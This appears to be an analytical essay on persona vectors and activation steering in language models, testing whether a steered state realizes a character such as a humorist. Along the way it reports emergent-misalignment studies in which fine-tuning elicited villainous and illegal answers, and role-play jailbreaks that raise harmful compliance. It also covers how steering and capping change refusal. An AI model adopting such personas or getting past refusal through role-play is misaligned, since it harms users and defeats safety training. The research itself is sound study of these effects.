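Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, but Beckmann and Butlin point out that some fine-tuning methods can learn to add a constant vector to the residual stream at every step. If that vector is a multiple of a persona vector, the fine-tuning is itself steering. Most fine-tuning probably does more than this.

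*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) supports the same account in four other models with publicly available weights. Steering along single features raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned models almost back to their original rates. When Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text connected to these features, they kept finding stories about villains and domination. The villain persona therefore seems to come from human writing rather than from the fine-tuning data.

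Wang and colleagues report evidence against the claim that the toxic persona direction realizes the villain. Steering along different directions produced different kinds of misbehaviour. The toxic persona direction led to more illegal recommendations but not to more factual errors, while a direction for sarcasm and satire did lead to factual errors. Each fine-tuned model had its own mixture of misbehaviours, and no single direction reproduced any of these mixtures. If the villain is the character that a fine-tuned model displays, each direction on its own seems to lack one of that character's powers. Activity along several directions at once would be a better candidate. This argument isn't conclusive, because a run may have a power that it rarely uses, and the tests measured only how often each kind of misbehaviour occurred.

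The degree of activity may matter too. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, but the measured misalignment was still zero. A little activity along a direction evidently isn't enough to make a model act misaligned.

### The gateway hypothesis

Beckmann and Butlin propose that persona vectors are "gateway features", single directions that control access to broad sets of computations already present in a model's weights. Their main argument comes from emergent misalignment. They describe an experiment in which Dunefsky and Cohan trained a model to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files. After this training, the model named Hitler when asked whom it would invite to dinner. Learning to give a file-deleting command could not have taught the model which dinner guests an evil character would choose, so it must already have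 been able to work this out, and the training must have made it more likely to do so.

There is also some evidence that a persona changes how a model evaluates tasks, not only how it words its answers. Beckmann and Butlin cite work by Gilg and colleagues on a direction that tracks how much a model likes a task. In the default assistant, this direction is strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email. When the model displays an evil persona, the same direction becomes strongly active for phishing.

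I find the first half of the hypothesis more convincing than the second.

The computations existed before the fine-tuning, but the direction could still work by changing many outputs slightly rather than by switching computations on or off. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that different personas may largely share the same machinery, with persona vectors adjusting how it runs.

On either reading, most of what a character can do depends on the rest of the network. This makes it easier for the direction to satisfy the subset condition, because its conditional powers include whatever the rest of the network would do once the direction is active. It also means we should expect side effects. If the computations for joking are entangled with those for slang and film trivia, a direction that brings out joking will tend to bring out slang and film trivia too.

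### Overlapping directions

Some side effects follow from simple geometry. Suppose a later layer measures informality by how far the residual stream lies along a direction u of length 1. Its reading is the dot product u·h. After steering, the reading becomes

u·(h + αv) = u·h + α|v| cos θ

where |v| is the length of the humour vector and θ is the angle between the two directions.

As an illustration, let v have length 10 and let its cosine with u be 0.3. A multiplier of 1 then raises the reading along the humour direction by 10 and the informality reading by 3. A multiplier of 2 raises them by 20 and 6. No choice of multiplier changes the ratio. (The text needn't become informal in the same proportion, because the later layers don't respond to their readings in a straight line.)

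A cosine of 0.3 is far more than chance would produce in a space with 4,000 dimensions, where two directions picked at random typically have a cosine of about 0.016. Wang and colleagues found that the directions of their misaligned persona features were significantly more similar to each other than those of random features, though not identical.

Overlap of this kind gives the steered state extra powers, which the subset condition allows. It could also take powers away. If the humour vector has a negative cosine with a direction that later layers use to keep track of the question, steering toward humour will make the model worse at keeping track of it. The prompt that puts being funny ahead of efficiency might well have a similar effect.

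We could test whether overlap explains a side effect by removing the overlap. Subtracting the informality component from v gives a new vector, v − (u·v)u, and adding this vector leaves the informality reading unchanged. In the illustration, it raises the reading along the original humour direction by 9.1 instead of 10. If the model still joked but stopped using slang, its humour would not depend on informality. If the slang remained, later layers would presumably be producing it as part of producing the jokes.

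### How normalization shrinks everything else

Steering can also weaken features that have no overlap with the vector. Before each attention step and each perceptron block, models such as Qwen and Llama make a copy of the residual stream and rescale it to a standard size. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, give the formula for the usual method, RMSNorm:

RMSNorm(h) = g ⊙ h / RMS(h), with RMS(h) = √((h₁² + … + h_d²) / d)

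Here d is the number of components in h, g is a list of weights fixed in training, and ⊙ means multiplying component by component. However long h is, h / RMS(h) has length √d. The weights in g then stretch some components more than others. This is one reason normalization can also rotate vectors, as *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) reports. But g is the same with and without steering, so it doesn't affect the comparison that follows.

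Suppose h has length 100 and we add a vector of length 75 at right angles to it. By Pythagoras' theorem, the sum has length 125. Normalization then divides by something proportional to 125 instead of 100, so everything that was in h reaches the next layer at 80% of its former strength. The table shows the same calculation for other multipliers.

| Multiplier | Length added | Length of the sum | Strength of everything else | Cosine with the humour direction |
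|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 37.5 | 106.8 | 94% | 0.35 |
| 1 | 75 | 125 | 80% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 150 | 180.3 | 55% | 0.83 |
| 3 | 225 | 246.2 | 41% | 0.91 |

At first, steering adds a lot of humour with little loss elsewhere, but the trade-off worsens as the strength increases. Going from 2 to 3 adds only 0.08 to the cosine but reduces the share of everything else, including the recycling question and the grammar of the current sentence, by another 14 percentage points. The real replies deteriorated in a broadly similar way, though the lengths here are invented and other explanations would fit too.

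This loss doesn't depend on what the vector represents, so even a vector that no later layer uses would weaken everything else by the same amount. Normalization could therefore produce missing powers for reasons unrelated to humour.

### Tests of the normalization explanation

If later layers respond only to these relative strengths, the length of the steered vector shouldn't matter once its direction is fixed. Vu and Nguyen argue for something close to this view and recommend rotating activations instead of adding to them. Their method rotates only the part of h that lies in a fixed plane. The rest of h keeps its full strength, so the size of the part in the plane limits how far h can move toward the target.

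Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested the role of activation length more directly, with six steering rules on seven models. They compared two rules that give every token the same cosine with the target direction. One adds enough of the vector to reach that cosine and lets the activation's length grow, while the other rotates the activation and keeps its length fixed. The next layer's normalized input points the same way under both rules, but at high cosines the fixed-length rule damaged fluency and general ability much more. At a cosine of 0.7, making the rotated vector 20% longer improved perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of about 1.8 and hardly changed the effect on the target concept.

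So relative strength at the next layer can't be the whole explanation. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that length limits how much information a token can carry, so a strong concept leaves less room for the rest. When the length is fixed and the cosine is γ, the part of the vector at right angles to the target shrinks to √(1 − γ²) of the original length. That is 80% at a cosine of 0.6, as in the illustration, and 71% at 0.7. Making the vector 20% longer raises the 71% to 86%. This could matter because later layers add their outputs to the residual stream, not to the normalized copy. If the original content of the stream is smaller, those additions can outweigh it more easily.

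In another of their comparisons, however, Aparin and Gaintseva added the same vector to every token, and shrinking the result back to its original length made very little difference, as the simple normalization account predicts. They think the way steering spreads its effect across tokens matters as well. They steered for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity, at a single layer in each model, so personas may not behave the same way.

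A control that steers with a random vector of the same length as the humour vector would help show how much of the damage in persona steering comes from normalization. If coherence scores fell just as far with the random vector, the humour vector's content would not be the cause. If they did not fall, the damage would have to come from something the humour vector contains, such as its overlaps with other directions.

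## How a character's causal powers could be specified

To decide whether a loss of coherence amounts to a missing power, we need a list of the character's powers that comes from somewhere other than the steered model.

### Why the list can't come from steering

An engineer could define the humorous character as everything Qwen does when steered along the humour vector at a multiplier of 1, including making puns, riffing on Bruce Willis and using the word "gotta". The steered model can do all of these things, so the subset condition holds. But the same method would also satisfy the condition at a multiplier of 2.5, where the model does little except repeat the word "like", or with a vector of random numbers. The method therefore can't test the condition, because no result could violate it.

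The same problem can arise later. An engineer might start with an independent list, notice that the steered model no longer tells people to rinse their bottles, and decide that this was never one of a humorist's powers. That may well be right, but if the engineer removes every missing power from the list in this way, the condition again holds whatever happens. The engineer could instead fix the list before steering, just as medical researchers avoid a similar temptation by registering the outcomes they will measure before a trial begins.

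The list can also be more or less independent of the vector. If we made the list by observing Qwen under the same prompts used to build the humour vector, any slang those prompts encouraged would probably appear in both. The condition could still fail, because the vector might not reproduce all of the prompts' effects, but the comparison would be biased toward success. Using different prompts for the list would reduce the bias.

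The list also has to cover untried situations, because a power concerns what would happen as well as what has happened. Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, distinguishes three things people may recognize when they say a reply sounds like Claude, Anthropic's chat model. The first is a set of catchphrases, such as calling part of an argument "load-bearing". The second is a public stereotype, the features people expect an imitation to show. The third is a character in a fuller sense, an organization of tendencies that survives changes of topic and vocabulary and lets us predict new replies. Loi compares such a character to David Gilmour's guitar style, which experienced listeners can recognize in a solo they have never heard.

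Loi proposes a test for whether Claude has such a character, but doesn't claim to have shown that it does. Researchers would take replies from unfamiliar tasks, remove the brand name and familiar phrases, and check whether people still agree about how Claude-like each reply is. The same test would also work for humour. If readers could no longer pick out Qwen's humorous replies after researchers removed the slang and stock gags, there would be little to list except a stereotype.

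### A written description

The simplest way to list a character's causal powers is to describe the character in words and work out what anyone who fits the description can do. For example, Izawa and colleagues define humour as playful or witty language meant to amuse, so a humorous character has powers such as making a pun, exaggerating for effect and answering an insult with a joke.

The most garbled recycling reply seems not to fit this definition, because language can't amuse people who can't follow it. But the definition doesn't include informality, topics or correct advice, so a funny recycling guide that lists batteries under the paper bin would still fit.

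A one-sentence description settles very few cases. For example, it leaves open whether a humorous character would joke with someone whose father has just died, or whether the character knows when to stop. A longer description could settle these questions, but its author would have to choose the answers and might write down the stereotype.

A description can also include powers that the model doesn't have in any state. People often tell chatbots to act like world-class experts, and a fair description of such an expert would include getting difficult questions right. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports a test of six models on graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law. Expert personas didn't consistently improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it. If the description determines the expert's powers, those models weren't displaying the expert, even if they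 sounded learned. Anyone who finds this too strict has a reason to specify a character's powers by starting from what models do when they play the part.

### The same model under a prompt

We could instead instruct the model to be humorous, ask it a wide range of questions without steering it, and list what it does. The list would then include only behavior that the model can produce. We also wouldn't have to guess how tactful the character is, because we could see whether Qwen jokes with bereaved users when instructed to be humorous.

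For the recycling question, this method gives a stricter list than the written definition does. Under a humorous prompt alone, Qwen combined jokes with usable advice. If it does so regularly, combining them is one of the character's powers, and a steered state that can't do both lacks that power.

Prompts have side effects too. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) reports that expert-role prompts made replies longer and gave them more depth of expertise, but also made them less clear and direct. The gains in depth seemed to come more from style than from better facts. A list of everything the prompt changes would include being hard to follow, which is not one of an expert's powers. To remove it from the list, we need a prior idea of what an expert is, so we again depend on a written description.

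### How deep a prompted role goes

A prompted role might also be a shallow version of the character. In *Personascope*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a panel of 30 test items to measure adoption depth and value drift. Adoption depth is how fully a model speaks as a character and how well it keeps this up under pressure, such as when the user asks it to step out of the role. Value drift is how far the model's conduct moves toward harm.

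Researchers used several methods to give GPT-4.1 the character of Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Every version introduced itself as Voldemort or Tom Riddle, his original name. The researchers then asked each version how a leader could silence critical journalists. The version that had only seen some biographical questions and answers in its context refused to help, while the versions with a system prompt or fine-tuning gave advice.

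The examples in context produced a shallow role, but the two-sentence system prompt didn't. It matched or beat plain fine-tuning on every measure of identity, for both Voldemort and Stalin, though fine-tuning caused more value drift on a few tests. One reader of the post objected that earlier work had found a large gap between prompting and fine-tuning on adversarial prompts, so the result may not hold when users try hard to break the role.

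Adoption depth also depends on the model. With system prompts, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.96 and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.35. These numbers are rough because most come from eight samples per test item and the wording of the questions strongly affects them. On one item, the score for a fine-tuned version fell from 0.80 to 0 when the researchers replaced a leading question with an open one.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether playing a character changes what a model represents as true. They used a truth probe, a simple classifier that learns to tell true statements from false ones by the model's activations. Their main tests covered 15 historical characters, ten of them real people such as Darwin. For each character they wrote 120 false statements that the character would probably have believed, such as that light travels through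 an ether. If playing Darwin changes what the model represents as true, the probe's scores for his statements should move toward 1, on a scale where 0 is the average score for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

They also tested behaviour. They inserted a false claim as the model's own statement, objected that many experts disagree, and recorded how often the model maintained the claim. Separately, they asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

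| Training | Shift toward "true" | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning on a character's replies | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Open Character Training teaches a model a short written constitution for the character and then trains it on its own in-character descriptions of itself. The last row is based on different false statements, and its probe figure covers only those that deny or praise historical atrocities, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

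Prompts and in-context examples barely changed the truth representation, and neither did plain fine-tuning. This fits Berczi and colleagues' view that training doesn't automatically give a deeper character than prompting. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that the probe may track how plausible or coherent a statement is instead of whether the model believes it. They also found that a model often took back a claim while still talking like Darwin, so it can give up the character's beliefs and keep the voice.

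Neither study included a comedian, but both suggest what a list of causal powers based on a prompt might omit. A shallow humorist may make puns when asked but return to plain advice as soon as the user complains. A list drawn from that role would omit joking under pressure, so a steered model would match it more easily than it should. It would be better to produce the character in several ways and check how long it lasts.

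### Typical causes and effects

We can define humour, as philosophers often define pain, by its typical causes and effects. We collect commonplaces about humour, replace "humour" in them with a blank, and say that a humorous state is whatever fills the blank. An invitation to joke or an absurdity in the question typically causes the state, which then leads to wordplay and exaggeration. When combined with the recognition that the user is upset, the state leads to holding back.

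Because the definition mentions other states, it gives us conditional powers directly, like those in Shoemaker's example of the belief about rain. Only the effects belong on the list, however. Leaving out the causes helps, because a vector added at layer 20 is a very untypical cause of humour. Some of the causes do reappear as effects. For example, one power of a run already in the character is that it should answer a user's joke with another joke.

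The weak point is the word "typically". Wandering off the subject is typical of a stand-up routine but unusual in a funny recycling guide. Someone therefore has to decide which commonplaces matter, and the same disagreements arise as with the written description.

It is also unclear how to check the parts of the definition that mention other states. One such part might be that a humorous run would rather amuse than inform, or that it doesn't believe its own exaggerations. Beckmann and Butlin note that representationalists, who think beliefs and desires have to be inner representations, would look for a representation that plays the right role in the model's processing. Researchers can use probes to look for one, but a probe's readings may depend on which character the model is displaying.

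### Inner measures that change with the character

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found the preference direction that Beckmann and Butlin use in their discussion of gateway features. They offered Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, recorded which task the model chose, and fitted a score for each task to those choices. Then they trained a linear probe to predict the scores from the model's activations. On Gemma, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was about 0.87 for tasks the probe hadn't seen.

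They also paired 500 harmful requests with harmless requests on the same topics. When Gemma was in its default character, the probe scored the harmful tasks 4.52 points lower on average than their harmless partners. Under a prompt for an evil persona, it scored them 1.15 points higher. A probe that used only the conversation's text, processed by a separate model, didn't show this reversal, so the change doesn't seem to come from the wording alone.

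The direction seems to play a similar role in different characters. Adding it to the activations for one task and subtracting it from those for another moved the chance that Gemma would choose the favoured task from about 5% to about 95%, averaged over six personas. But on open-ended questions, steering along it could make the evil persona more evil and a contrarian persona more contrarian, while the same steering produced no measurable increase in evil in the default character. Activity along this direction evidently gives a run different powers depending on the character, so a list of those powers has to state the character as a condition.

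A model's representation of truth can change during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a direction that separated correct from incorrect yes-or-no answers in Gemma 3. To make sure that it didn't just track which answer the model was supposed to give, they included examples in which the user had declared an "opposite day" and asked for wrong answers. They then replayed conversations in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness, or presents itself as a god and talks about chakras. Answers to general science questions stayed roughly where they were along the direction, but correct and incorrect answers to questions about the conversation's subject switched sides.

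This seems to conflict with Sturgeon and colleagues, who found that prompts hardly move the truth representation, but the experiments differed. Sturgeon and colleagues used a system prompt and statements about the past, while Lampinen and colleagues used conversations that built up over several turns and asked about what had just come up in them. Framing also matters, since Lampinen and colleagues saw a much weaker change when the context was a story clearly presented as science fiction.

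A probe fitted to the helpful assistant may give the wrong reading for a humorist. We could refit it on runs that display the humorous character, but we would need another way to identify those runs. If we used steering to identify them, we would again be taking the list of causal powers from the steered model.

### A region of activations

We might be able to tell from the model's activations when a character is present. We could find the range of activations in which the humorous character appears and record what the model does there. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) provides the most thorough map of such ranges. It studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B with 275 roles, including an editor, a comedian, a ghost and a hive.

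The models answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts per role, for a total of 1,200 replies per role. A judge model labelled each reply as playing the role fully, partly or not at all. For each role, Lu and colleagues averaged the activations over the replies that fully played it and, separately, over those that partly played it, and dropped any group with fewer than ten replies. This gave 377 to 463 role vectors, depending on the model.

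They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In a space with thousands of dimensions, between 4 and 19 directions were enough to account for 70% of the variation among the roles. But the same directions account for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations across ordinary chat replies. The rest probably carries information about content and syntax.

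The main direction is much the same in all three models. Roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant are at one end, and roles such as bard, ghost and leviathan are at the other. The default assistant is almost at the evaluator's end of this direction, but well inside the range on each of the next nine.

Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average activation of the fully played roles. When they told Qwen to act as a debugger, it still gave its name as Qwen. After they steered it partway from the assistant end of the axis, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years of experience. When they steered it further, it called itself C-17 and talked about praying to the god of the code.

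Models also move along the axis without steering. In simulated conversations about coding and writing, they stayed near the assistant's end, but drifted away when users talked about emotional problems or pressed them on whether AI systems are self-aware.

The map gives a little evidence about humour. In Qwen, the comedian is one of the five roles least similar to the default assistant. In Llama, the comedian lies toward one end of the second direction, along with the teenager, the amateur, the fool and the procrastinator. If this region defines the humorous character, that character is probably also informal, at least in Llama. This is inferred from the comedian's neighbours, because nobody has measured how formal the replies in the region are.

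### Capping activations

Lu and colleagues also tried to keep models inside the assistant's range. Their method, activation capping, changes an activation vector h to

h′ = h − v · min(v·h − τ, 0)

where v is the Assistant Axis, scaled here to length 1, and τ is the lowest reading allowed. Suppose τ is 10. If the reading v·h is 6, the minimum is −4, so the formula adds 4v and raises the reading to 10. If the reading is 12, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. Ordinary steering would push both vectors by the same amount.

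They set τ at the 25th percentile of the readings from the replies they had used to map the roles. They capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all middle or later layers. To test the effect on harm, they used 1,100 jailbreaks, prompts that tell a model to play someone who would comply with a harmful request. Without capping, jailbreaks of this kind succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time across the three models.

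Capping cut the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Some settings slightly improved the scores. Capping may work slightly less well than these results suggest, because the researchers chose the settings that performed best on these same tests. They report capping only for Qwen and Llama, and many jailbreaks would still succeed after a 60% cut.

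Ability may still depend on a model's position on the axis. Practical and technical requests tend to keep a model near the assistant's end even without the cap, so the cap may have corrected little while the model was doing mathematics.

In one conversation, the user told Qwen to play a broker who deals in insider information. The capped model accepted the role but refused the harmful requests or suggested legal alternatives. If the broker's character includes a willingness to sell secrets, the capped model kept the role in name but lost one of the character's powers.

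### What a region can't settle

The regions come from prompted roles, so if those roles are shallow, the regions will be too. We can also infer little about conduct from position on a single axis. An angel and a demon lie at about the same distance from the assistant, but a model that has just played the demon is more likely to comply with a harmful request. We would need the position along many directions, and Lu and colleagues think the assistant probably doesn't correspond to a straight line at all. They add that some aspects of the assistant may be encoded in the model's weights without appearing in the activations.

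The boundary of a region is also hard to locate. Conversations drift gradually, and the 25th percentile was a good engineering choice, not a discovery about where a character ends. The same difficulty affects two proposals by Beckmann and Butlin about which parts of a language model might count as minds. One picks out the stretch of a conversation that stays in a single persona region, and the other groups all such stretches in the same model. As Loi notes, both need persona regions to be fairly discrete and stable.

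The most serious problem is that if being in the humorous character just means having activations in a certain region, then the character and its supposed realizer are the same property, so we can't test whether one realizes the other. Llama and Qwen could never share the character either, because a region of one model's activation space is not a region of the other's. It seems better to use a region to find runs that are likely examples of the humorous character, and then list the character's causal powers based on what those runs do.

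### Beliefs and desires

Interpretationists say that something has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it predicts its behaviour well enough. We might attribute to the humorous character a desire to amuse, a belief that the user wants to know about recycling, and some beliefs about what the user would find funny. From a few attitudes like these, we can work out what the character would do in any number of new situations. We can also explain restraint, because the desire to amuse gives the character a reason not to joke if it believes that the user is grieving.

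The character will use slang only if it believes slang is funny, and will change the subject only if doing so improves the joke. It also needs some knowledge. A run can't produce a pun on "can" unless it represents both the container and the verb, but the character doesn't need to know which bin takes bottle tops.

By this method, the most garbled reply clearly doesn't display a humorous character, whatever score the judge model gave it. No sensible set of beliefs and desires predicts a page of "like", and we would do better by guessing that the next word will be "like" again.

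The method's weakness is that different attitudes fit the same replies. A character may tell jokes because it wants to amuse or because it wants to please a user who asked for jokes. We could distinguish these by introducing a user who hates jokes. Choosing the attitudes to fit the steered replies would also bring back the circularity, so we should choose them using unsteered runs and then test their predictions on new questions.

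### Whether a character has powers of its own

All these methods assume that a character has causal powers to list. According to *Fictionalism about Personas*, personas are fictional characters that a model generates. Sherlock Holmes can solve crimes only in the stories, and Conan Doyle wrote all his deductions. If humorous characters are like Holmes, they have no causal powers of their own, because the model has the power to write jokes and the character is part of what it writes.

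The paper argues that realism, the view that the model really has the persona's mental states, cannot explain how such states would arise from training. It also rejects the view that the model simulates the persona, which it says raises difficult conceptual questions if taken literally. If fictionalism is right, a character's set of powers is empty, which is the case Wilson's definition excludes.

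In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) defend a kind of realism. They reply mainly to Jonathan Birch, who thinks the lasting character in a chat is an illusion in the user's mind, partly because different data centres may process different steps of the conversation. They use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of a real pattern, a regularity that lets us describe and predict something without listing every detail. On this view, attributing beliefs and desires to a character picks out a real pattern if no lower-level description predicts the conversation as efficiently.

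They raise an objection to their own view using a game of Dungeons and Dragons. Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. Callum can predict the game by thinking about what the queen wants. But he can predict it just as well by thinking about Roberta, who wants to keep the game going and has beliefs about how the queen would behave. The second approach needs only two minds instead of four and still works when a player breaks character, so the queen doesn't have a mind of her own.

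Keeling and Street argue that a chatbot's character differs from the queen because there is no counterpart to Roberta behind it. Several models may contribute to one conversation, and there is early evidence that chat models behave in ways that make no psychological sense outside a dialogue. The character is also not just imagined by the user, unlike the personality of the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. Two users who disagree about whether a chatbot will refuse a request can ask it and find out, whereas if the castaway's brother joined him on the island, the two would have no reason to agree about what the ball would do next.

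This last argument is less convincing than it seems, because two readers can also disagree about what Holmes will do and settle the matter with the next chapter. A realist would say that Conan Doyle's mind explains why their predictions succeed. So the dispute depends on whether anything in a language model plays the author's role. Gilg and colleagues looked for preferences that all of a model's personas share, as we might expect if a single agent were playing them all, and found no clear sign of them, which slightly supports the realists. But Anthropic compares language models to actors or authors in its persona selection model, and a fictionalist may say that an author can create a coherent character without having a coherent personality.

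The subset test doesn't require settling whether the character is real. It concerns the property of displaying the humorous character, and a run with that property can make a user laugh even if the humorist is no more real than Sherlock Holmes. Fictionalists and realists could therefore agree on a list of what such runs can do.

Realism raises a different difficulty. Keeling and Street locate the character in the conversation between the user and the model, not inside the model. A realizer and what it realizes must belong to the same thing, so we would have to compare the character with a property of the conversation, such as that of including a model run that is active along the humour direction.

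### The humorous character on five lists

The table shows the verdict under each method for three common side effects. No method has an agreed rule for these cases, so the verdicts are judgments rather than measurements.

| Source of the list | Informality | Changed topics | Factual ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | Outside | Outside | Outside, beyond what a joke requires |
| Behaviour under a prompt | Inside if the prompted runs are regularly informal | Outside; keeping to the question is inside | Inside, if the prompted runs regularly give usable advice |
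| Typical causes and effects | Outside; slang is only one way to amuse | Inside for comic detours | A condition for joking, not a power of the character |
| Region of activations | Probably inside in Llama | Probably outside, since the map of roles leaves out most information about content | Unclear |
| Beliefs and desires | Inside only if the character believes that slang is funny | Inside when a detour serves the joke | Inside only for what the jokes depend on |

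The disagreement about whether informality belongs to the character matters less than it seems, because steering toward humour apparently makes the model more informal, so the subset condition holds either way. The condition would fail only if the character also included the ability to be deadpan and the steered model could no longer write a formal sentence.

Factual ability is different because steering takes it away. If a steered Qwen can still make good jokes about bottles but can't say which bin they go in, it satisfies the written description but lacks a power on the list from prompted behaviour. Anyone who claims that it realizes the humorous character therefore has to specify which list they are using. But the power to make a joke that a reader can follow belongs on all five lists, so a state that has really lost it doesn't realize the character on any of them.

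## Changes in tone, topic, other traits and refusal

Steering usually changes more than its target, even when the replies stay fluent. Adarsh and colleagues measured shifts in formality and other features of style. Steering also changes other traits and can affect how readily a model refuses harmful requests. The subset account seems compatible with these side effects, because a realizer may have powers that the character lacks. But this conclusion becomes harder to defend when we ask what it means to add one property to another, and how many characters a single state would then realize.

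### Side effects among 67 behaviours

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) made the most systematic count of side effects, in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They made vectors for 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness, taking initiative and admitting uncertainty, in two Gemma models and Qwen2.5-7B. Between 47 and 52 vectors per model reliably changed the behaviour they were made for. The researchers steered with each of these vectors at five strengths on 96 prompts, including a request to fix some code and an angry complaint about an app. A judge model scored every reply from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. The researchers used only strengths at which the text didn't break down, so the results don't just reflect garbled replies.

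Each steering vector changed an average of 22 to 33 other behaviours, depending on the model. The typical significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while steering in a random direction moved the scores by about 0.007. In the smallest model, steering toward initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering toward detecting harmful intent changed 9.

A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in these effects. It ranged from terse replies to replies that took more initiative, explained more and gave the user more guidance. Reply length explained at most 19% of the effects, so the pattern isn't only a matter of word count. It also isn't simply how these behaviours go together in ordinary text, because in replies without steering the main pattern accounted for only about 10% of the variation.

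Overlap between the vectors explains little of the variation in side effects, no more than 23% even with the best measure of similarity. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so if overlap alone caused the side effects, steering toward either of two behaviours would shift the other in the same direction. But in the smallest model, steering toward thoroughness made replies admit more uncertainty, whereas steering toward admitting uncertainty made them less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that affected each other significantly, 18% to 26% showed opposite effects like this.

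Ong and colleagues did better by estimating how the layers after the injection point would transform a vector. Using only ordinary replies, they fitted a linear map from the steered layer to one four or five layers later, and trained probes at that later layer to recognize each behaviour. For the side effects it predicted to be largest, this method correctly predicted whether a behaviour would increase or decrease 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common outcome. Many side effects therefore seem to come from the way later layers normally process a vector. However, all these scores depend on judge models, and blind human ratings reproduced the judge's ordering on only 4 of 15 behaviours.

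The Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) also overlap. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) made a direction for each trait in several models and found that three dimensions held 93% to 96% of the variation among the five. The directions clearly aren't independent, but the result is less striking than it sounds, because three dimensions would hold 60% of the variation even among five perpendicular directions of equal length, or 75% if we first subtracted their average. Removing the overlap may not help much, since Ong and colleagues cite later work by Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim in which traits still interfered with each other after the researchers had made their vectors perpendicular.

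None of these experiments measured changes of topic. The best evidence for them is still the falling relevance scores in *What Can We Actually Steer?* and samples such as the one that moved from recycling advice to Bruce Willis.

### Training with a vector and then removing it

Most steering experiments add a vector while a model is answering. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) studied a different technique in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. Engineers add a vector for a bad trait while they fine-tune a model, then remove it before anyone uses the model. If the vector already supplies the trait during training, fine-tuning should build less of the trait into the weights, so the model should show less of it once the vector is gone.

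Tang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on data that encourages them to hallucinate, or confidently make up information, while adding a hallucination vector at multipliers from 0 to 3. They then removed the vector and tested the models on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The attack success rate is the percentage of these requests that a model complied with.

| Model | Attack success, trained without the vector | Attack success, trained with it at 3 | Hallucination score, trained with it at 3 |
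|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

Attack success fell by 39 to 85 percentage points, although the models still hallucinated a great deal. Most of the drop occurred by a multiplier of 1.25, where the hallucination score was above 96% on every model. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, varied by at most 2.1 points within any series of multipliers. Someone who checked only knowledge and the target trait would therefore have missed the largest change.

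The improvement was uneven. The two Qwen models still complied with 25% to 43% of the unsafe requests in another set, XSTest, even at high multipliers. Llama's attack success rate fell to 14.5% at a multiplier of 2.25 and then rose again.

Steering with a vector for sycophancy, the habit of flattering and agreeing with users, had small and contradictory effects. In Llama, attack success on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance on XSTest fell. In the larger Qwen model, attack success on HarmBench did not change, results on a third test improved, and compliance on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%.

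Without any vector, the three models complied with 8%, 20% and 48% of the HarmBench requests after training on the sycophancy data, but with 61%, 72% and 91% after training on the hallucination data. Tang and colleagues conclude that the hallucination data seems to have weakened refusal, and that the large effect of the hallucination vector may largely have come from counteracting this. They also ran each setting only once. Their results are good evidence that refusal can change while knowledge scores stay the same, but weaker evidence that the hallucination direction has a special connection with refusal.

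### Why these effects look like extra powers

If a run steered toward humour can do everything on the humorous character's list, the subset condition holds. The run's longer replies, slang and readiness to admit uncertainty are then extra powers, which the condition allows.

Some side effects are reductions, but these needn't be missing powers. Heating a pan gives it the power to melt butter and stops it from keeping butter solid, but that loss doesn't make the pan any less hot. A reduction matters only if the behaviour that becomes rarer belongs to the character we are interested in. Suppose a humour vector made a model refuse fewer dangerous requests. The helpful assistant would have lost something, because refusing such requests is part of how it behaves, but the humorist need not have. Even for the assistant, a lower refusal rate doesn't prove that a power was lost, since the model may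 still be able to refuse.

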